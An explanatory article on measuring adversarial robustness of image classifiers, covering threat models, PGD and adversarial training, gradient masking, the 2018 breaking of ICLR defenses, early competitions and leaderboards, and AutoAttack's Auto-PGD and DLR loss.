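# Robust-Accuracy Leaderboards and Progress in Adversarial Defenses

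## What robust accuracy is and why it is hard to measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after the researchers added a small computed pattern. Many groups have since proposed defenses, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make such attacks fail. From 2020, researchers came to compare these defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within fixed limits. AutoAttack became the standard attack for measuring robust accuracy, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench ranked the defenses.

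Most of the numbers concern two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky and two colleagues assembled, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of the images are reserved for testing. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

### Threat models and norm budgets

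A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how they may change the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the 1883 rule, still followed in security, of assuming that the adversary knows how the system works. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

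As to the changes, researchers limit their size with a norm. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to one image, with one entry per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so $\delta$ has 3,072 entries. Two norms matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The norm budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm that the attacker's change may have.

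Nearly every CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The denominator is 255 because CIFAR-10 files store each pixel value as one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The budget lets the attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values independently by up to 8 of those 255 steps, so a green value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

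RobustBench uses limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and a tighter 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, moving every value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An attacker under the ℓ2 limit can move a single value by 127/255, far beyond the ℓ∞ limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a score under one norm does not guarantee robustness under the other.

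*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, uses perturbation budgets from earlier work at which the true label should stay the same. The budget needs an upper limit because at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which could only mean that its attack was too weak.

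### The definition, and why nobody can compute it exactly

Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ the test images with their correct labels, and $\Delta$ the set of changes that the threat model permits. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test images, is the same sum with $\delta=0$ only. Since making no change is always permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

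Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the model must be right for every altered version of an image within the budget, whereas clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives up to roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. Sampling some of them at random does not help much, because robust accuracy depends on the worst one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, for which a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

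Cleverer exact methods exist, but they can also take too long in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. If it were known which of the two cases applied to each unit, the whole network would reduce to linear arithmetic. The solver sometimes has to try one case and backtrack if it leads to a contradiction, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every unit. The same paper proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of verification methods, cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius within which a network is truly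 robust. In June 2026, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still described complete (exact) verifiers as having exponential worst-case running time.

### An upper bound from attacks, a lower bound from certificates

Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from above and below. Suppose an attack runs on 100 test images and finds a harmful change for 40 of them. Anyone can confirm those 40 failures by feeding the altered images to the model. The other 60 remain uncertain, because the model may be robust on them or the attack may have missed something. The attack therefore shows that robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

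A certificate works from the other side. The simplest kind is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value $v$ with the whole interval from $v-\varepsilon$ to $v+\varepsilon$ and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. At the end each class has a range of possible scores, and these ranges are certain to include everything that the attacker could bring about. If the lowest possible score of the correct class beats the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can fool the model on that image. But the intervals get wider at every layer, and soon include outputs that no real image would produce. Many images on which the model is in fact robust therefore fail the test, and the certified share comes out too low. Altogether:

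$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Occasionally the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certification nearly meet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network trained for certification on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, and its verified lower bound was 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Croce and Hein did not find provable defenses competitive on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. Certificates are weakest on models that weren't trained for them, and Melis and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks, which do best against attacks, are still hard to verify. For this reason RobustBench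 leaves out lower bounds. Its scores are all upper bounds, and how close they are to the true robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, one step is

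$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a tiny change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the permitted set. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. With $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$, a value that starts at 120 and keeps rising goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. For ℓ2, the projection scales the whole change down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the permitted set.

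The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how much measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Their network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The fast gradient sign method, a predecessor of PGD that takes a single large gradient step, reduced accuracy to 56.1%. PGD reduced it to 50.0% with 7 steps and to 45.8% with 20. The network and its true robust accuracy were the same throughout, and the stronger attacks only lowered the upper bound on that accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does no better, which is sensible but doesn't rule out a better attack of a different design.

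Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to a given image, while in the outer minimization the trainer looks for weights for which even that change does little harm. The trainer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. Each batch needs a fresh attack because adversarial examples made for the old weights no longer suit the new ones. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so each update needs seven extra gradient computations and training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

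To investigate whether PGD comes close to the true inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from $10^5$ random points around each of a handful of images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist. PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training can look more successful to the trainer than it is. A weak inner attack makes this problem much worse. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack at the larger budgets, the networks overfitted to it and had no robustness against PGD.

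### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks such as PGD fail without making the model robust. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs probabilities, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes those probabilities, and the attacker can use the gradient to decide how to alter the picture. If the same classifier outputs only the word "airplane", a tiny change to the picture doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured accuracy under PGD rises sharply, but every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

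An attacker can get around this by training a smooth substitute model to imitate the first and making adversarial examples for the substitute, which very often fool the original as well. Carlini and colleagues use this kind of attack to detect masking. An attack without access to gradients has less information than one with access and should do worse, so if it does better, that is strong evidence of masking. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. OpenAI found that early forms of adversarial training produced some masking by accident.

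### Taking the worst case image by image

Any one attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so a careful evaluation uses several attacks and must combine their results. For example, an evaluation might use two attacks, A and B, on ten test images that the model classifies correctly when unmodified.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Images 6–10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
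| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | correct | correct | correct | 70% |
| Attack B | correct | correct | broken | broken | broken | correct | 70% |
| A or B | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | correct | 50% |

Each attack alone breaks three images, so a paper that reports the two attacks on separate lines shows 70% twice, and the reader concludes that the model holds up at 70%. But the attacker in the threat model does not have to choose one method for the whole test set. Against images 1 and 2 attack A works, against 4 and 5 attack B does, and image 3 falls to both. Five images have a known adversarial example, and by the definition above the robust accuracy is at most 50%. The evaluator must therefore take the minimum over attacks for each image first and average over images afterwards:

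$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\;\le\;\;\min_{a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the altered image that attack $a$ returns. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side, though they add that the single best attack often comes close to it.

One of Croce and Hein's tests illustrates both halves of that advice. They ran AutoAttack's four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defense that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, which has a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Run separately, the attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The third attack broke no images, and the fourth, the strongest, was the only one that uses no gradients. The defense classified 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks, about two points less than under the strongest attack alone.

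## 2017 to 2019: broken defenses and the first public scoreboards

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD, and many defenses passed. To check whether that robustness was real, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows necessarily from how the defense works. Using new attacks within each paper's own threat model, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

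| Defense | How it works | Gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | compress the image, or rebuild it from patches of clean images | shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distance to neighbouring inputs | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
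| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units of the network at random | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image to a more probable one nearby | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar one from a generative network | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
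| Adversarial training (Mądry's group) | trains on PGD examples | usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | adds examples made against an earlier model | usable | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, which was tested at half that budget. Several of the defenses were originally combined with adversarial training, but the table gives their results without it. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a full defense.

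### How the attacks got past obfuscated gradients

A defense shatters gradients when one of its steps has no derivative or a misleading one. In the simplest case, the defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. Values of 117 and 119 both become 112, so the small change between them has no effect and the gradient is zero. Attack software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to the image and multiplies by the derivative of each step. A zero derivative at the rounding step therefore makes the whole gradient zero, and the attacker can't use it to learn anything about the classifier.

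Athalye and colleagues got round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the ordinary network. Since $g$ must leave the image looking much as it was, $g(x)\approx x$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to itself is 1. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense, rounding included, and on the way back pretends that $g$ did nothing:

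$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example, the network's gradient at 112 might show that a higher value would raise the loss. The attacker moves the pixel from 117 to 119, which still rounds to 112, and then to 121, which rounds to 128. The pixel has moved by 4, but the classifier's input has jumped by 16. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps.

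If $g$ is not close to the identity, an attack can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the pixel value 0.66 into 1111110000, and Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. When they also used an approximation on the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

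The thermometer paper had reported 80% accuracy at 8/255 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding. So the encoding had made the model less robust, because the model had been trained against a weak attack. The original paper already contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples transferred from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should be stronger, had left it at 80%.

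Randomness needs a different remedy. One of the ImageNet defenses took a 299×299 image, resized it to a random size of up to 330×330, and padded it with zeros at a random position to 331×331. That allows about 12,500 versions of each image, and a change that fools the classifier on one version may fail on the next. Its inventors had attacked a small fixed set of versions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which attacks the average over versions. The method depends on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

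$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation drawn from the set $T$. At every step the attacker draws a few transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean. Averaging tends to cancel out directions that help against only one transformation and keep those that work against most. A sample is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to try all 12,500. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier misclassified it in all ten trials. Against stochastic activation pruning, ten gradients per step were enough. Its inventors had tested that defense with a single gradient step.

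Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that process the image in a long loop before classifying it. The unrolled loop is an extremely deep network, and the product of so many derivatives shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. BPDA worked here too. Skipping PixelDefend's loop on the backward pass reduced its claimed accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. Attacks on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. In theory, an attacker can search the generator's own images for one that is close to the original and misclassified, since a perfect version of the defense would leave such an image unchanged. The real defense finds its replacement image by an imprecise search that doesn't preserve those images, which happened to block the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

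Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defenses whose claims held up. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, it kept over 70% accuracy, while the other, cascade adversarial training, kept about 15%.

### A checklist for evaluations

In February 2019, Athalye and Carlini, with Mądry and six others, turned this experience into a checklist of general advice. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several evaluations of defenses that others had since broken, and they sorted the items roughly by how much damage a mistake does.

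Mistakes at the top of the list can invalidate a claim. Researchers should state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense with an adaptive attack, report clean accuracy, list every attack setting, and release code and trained models. The call for code and models came from experience, because Athalye's group had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defenses than attacking them. Researchers should also check that the results make sense. An iterative attack must beat a single-step attack, a larger budget must never raise accuracy, and a plot of accuracy against budget should extend until accuracy reaches zero.

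The middle of the list covers pitfalls that apply to many defenses but not all. The recommended attacks include at least one that doesn't use gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, one transferred from a similar model, EOT for randomized defenses and BPDA for steps that can't be differentiated. Attacks must run until they converge, which on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps, though one evaluation needed a million. The attacks should also differ from one another. Running both PGD and the older basic iterative method adds little, because they are almost the same apart from PGD's random starting point.

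Tests for special cases appear further down. Evaluators can try 10,000 or more random perturbations per image, attack the model without its protective parts to see whether the attack works at all, and test a new attack on defenses already known to be broken.

Carlini and colleagues called the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and told readers not to follow them mechanically. They expected some useless defenses to pass every test, and pointed out that Mądry and colleagues' evaluation of their defense, one of the strongest known, did not satisfy every item. Their caution proved justified in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defenses, several of which had come with an attempted adaptive attack.

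Under the checklist, researchers who compare a new defense with an older one should also use the older one's corrected score. For example, if a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced the defense's score to 80%, they should cite 80%. This is easy only if somebody keeps a public record of corrections, which the scoreboards of those years did badly or not at all.

### Rankings of attacks on one model

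Mądry's group ran two early public rankings. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017), they released the training code and architecture of an adversarially trained network but kept its weights secret. Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3, and the organisers ranked the attacks by how far they lowered the network's accuracy. The best attack submitted while the weights were secret lowered accuracy to 92.76%. In October 2017 the group published the weights and made the contest white-box.

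The white-box table began with PGD at 92.52%, or 89.62% when the attacker restarted it from 50 random points. By August 2021, after nearly four years of submissions, the best attack had lowered this upper bound by 1.62 points, to 88.00%. The next two attacks stood at 88.04% and 88.06%, with gaps of four and two images between successive entries. The small improvement and the closeness of the top results are good evidence, though not proof, that the network's true robust accuracy is not far below 88%. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

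The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) followed the same format with a perturbation limit of 8/255. While the weights were secret, an initial entry reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. Once the weights were public, 20-step PGD reduced it to 47.04%, and by August 2018 a stronger attack had reduced it to 44.71%.

Both challenges held the defense fixed and let attacks compete against it. They tested this network very thoroughly, but researchers could not enter new defenses. Mądry's group had hoped that defense researchers would copy the format, each publishing a model for others to attack. Croce and colleagues note that attack researchers habitually tested new methods on Mądry's models and those of one other group, and they suspect that some attacks overfit to these models as a result.

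### Competitions with a deadline

In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition for NIPS (now NeurIPS) that ranked defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 107 defenses and 156 attacks as programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defenses on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images. For every batch of 100 images, they drew an ℓ∞ budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The attacks could not query the defenses, so each attack had to make images that would fool most classifiers. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

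A different defense would have won if the competition had ranked entries by worst-case accuracy instead of average accuracy. The winning entry, from a team at Tsinghua University, put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation, and it averaged 95.3%. After the competition, the organisers also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that reduced it most. The winner's worst-case accuracy was 11.8%. The highest was 53.6%, from a defense that had placed 24th with an average of 87.2%.

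Even that figure overstated robustness, because it was the lowest accuracy under any single attack, not the share of images classified correctly under every attack. One baseline averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% against one attack. Competitors could attack that model with full access because, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the paper behind it, its inventors had released it publicly after the first round.

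The results were also soon outdated. Submissions closed on 1 October 2017, and in March 2018 *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* presented an attack that fooled the top defenses and official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

Some of the same people designed the 2018 competition to repair these faults. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that defending against unspecific transferred attacks is much simpler than withstanding an attack made for one model. They therefore let each attack query the model up to 1,000 times per image, although it saw only the predicted label. They also set no fixed limit on the size of a change. Each attack looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool the model, and a defense's score on an image was its worst case, the smallest change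 found by any of the five leading attacks. The final score was the median over images.

The new rules favoured other methods. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) presented a variant of adversarial training that, according to its case study, placed first among about 2,000 submissions, 11.41% ahead of the runner-up in mean ℓ2 distance. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by a team that came second in one of the attack tracks, notes that denoisers like the 2017 winner were absent from the top models.

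Still, the 2018 scores were hard to use for anything else. The models classified small 64×64 images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the attackers had far less information about the models than white-box attackers do. The scores also depended on which five attacks were leading at the time, so results from different rounds were not quite comparable. Final entries were due on 1 November 2018, and Croce and colleagues wrote that competitions like these could capture the best defenses only at the time they were held.

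### RobustML and DEEPSEC

The RobustML website, which had no submission deadline, listed the robustness claims of published defenses next to the results of outside tests. A reader could see, for example, that a defense with a claimed robust accuracy of 80% had reached only 30% when outsiders tested it. Carlini and colleagues recommended the site for this purpose. But the site did not run attacks itself, and Croce and colleagues found that volunteers submitted evaluations too rarely to keep it representative of the state of the art. Few researchers tested other people's defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. A defense without an outside test was listed with only its inventors' result, so heavily tested defenses could look worse than untested ones.

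Ling and colleagues took the opposite approach with DEEPSEC, a uniform platform on which they rebuilt many attacks and defenses and tested them against each other. They presented it in 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, rejected most of the results. His most basic objection was that Ling and colleagues had made their adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. They called this a white-box evaluation, but the attacks never had access to the defenses. The 2017 competition had the same weakness, and it shared DEEPSEC's other weakness of scoring by averages.

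DEEPSEC's averages were odder than those of 2017 because they also combined results from different threat models. Carlini explained that a score of 60% described an attacker who picks a norm at random, choosing ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 (a count of the changed pixels) 5%, and then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random. This attacker would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would work this way. Most of the defenses with a stated threat model were claimed to be robust in only one norm, so the average also penalised them for attacks outside that claim.

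The perturbations were also too large. On CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues allowed ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2, three to six times the usual limit. Elsewhere they allowed changes of up to 0.6, enough to turn any image solid gray. In one table, attacks on MNIST succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. That cannot happen if the attacks work, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

Carlini also examined the code for four attacks and one defense, and found at least one significant flaw in each. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's results and 66% in his own version on the same model. Ling and colleagues had trained the PGD defense for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the 83 the method calls for, with too small a network and with clean images mixed in. This may be why they ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training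 and, on CIFAR-10, gave the best average to a defense that does worse than PGD training in every norm when attacked directly. Carlini checked only part of the platform, but these errors were enough to reverse the order of the defenses. He advised readers to disregard the three main tables, except as evidence of how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

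## 2020: AutoAttack and its re-test of published defenses

Many of DEEPSEC's problems came from attacks that its builders had implemented or configured badly. The 2019 checklist warns against such mistakes, but following it takes skill and patience, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could overestimate robust accuracy. In 2020 they published AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that runs the same way on every model and has no settings for the user to tune. They used it to re-test more than 50 models from 35 papers.

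Croce and Hein attributed the failures of ordinary PGD evaluations to the fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually maximizes, and the lack of other kinds of attack. AutoAttack therefore runs an improved version of PGD with two different losses, along with two other kinds of attack.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

The result of a PGD attack depends heavily on the step size, and the best step size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so an evaluation with 1,000 iterations isn't necessarily stronger than one with 100. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the whole permitted set and shortens them when progress stalls.

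One iteration under an ℓ∞ budget has two parts. With $\eta$ for the step size, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection back to the permitted set,

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

The upper line is an ordinary PGD step. The lower line adds momentum by moving three quarters of the way to the PGD step's endpoint and adding a quarter of the previous move. The starting step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. At a budget of 8, a pixel value that was originally 120 may lie anywhere from 112 to 128, so a step of 16 always takes it to one end of that range. Suppose the value has just moved from 124 to 120 and the gradient now points upwards. The PGD step alone would take it to 136, which the projection cuts to 128. With momentum, it moves to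 120 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 125.

Auto-PGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. They come at the fractions $p_0=0$ and $p_1=0.22$ of the planned iterations, and after that

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long opening stretch leaves time for exploration, and the reviews become more frequent as the search narrows. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

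1. Since the last checkpoint, the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps. At the first review this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
2. The algorithm did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Condition 2 detects an attack that is cycling through the same loss values. For example, if the loss repeatedly goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0, it rises in three steps out of four, which satisfies the 75% rule, but it never gets past 1.3.

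Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best point found. If every checkpoint up to iteration 93 triggers a halving, the step size shrinks from 16 to 0.125.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first, because it explored for longer, but ended higher. On a wider set of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32. Most of the models on which it did worse had masked gradients, and on those the extreme fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a step amounts to a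 random search with some guidance from the gradient. On one such model, PGD with this step left 62.52% accuracy and Auto-PGD left 69.36%, so adjusting the step size automatically does not overcome gradient masking.

### How large logits blind the cross-entropy loss

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, the softmax function computes $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ from the logits $z$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the image is

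$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, then the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to zero, and the whole gradient nearly disappears. A model can reach that state just by multiplying all its logits by a constant, which never changes which logit is highest. Take an image of a cat and a model with four classes:

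| Logits multiplied by | Cat | Dog | Deer | Frog | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.862 | 0.117 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |

These three classifiers give the same answer for every possible image, so they have the same adversarial examples. Software usually does these calculations in single precision, which cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the bottom row, it stores the probability of dog as 0 and the probability of cat as exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the size of the gradient would not affect an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign.

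In 2020, Pang and colleagues published a defense that trained a CIFAR-10 network with a new loss, and they warned that PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss performed poorly against it. Croce and Hein confirmed this in a later version of *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), where PGD at 8/255 left the network with 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the network's logits by a million and ran PGD again, accuracy fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%.

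### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Carlini and Wagner had proposed a simpler loss in 2017, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it doesn't pass through the softmax. But it still depends on scale. In the table above it would be −2, −20 and −200, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, is

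$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. For the cat image this gives (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives (300 − 500)/(500 − 100), which is again −0.5, because the factor cancels. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing either, since both differences stay the same. The loss is therefore the same function of the image for all three classifiers, and so is its gradient.

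The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the numerator would be the negative of the denominator for every correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1. With the third-highest, the loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't.

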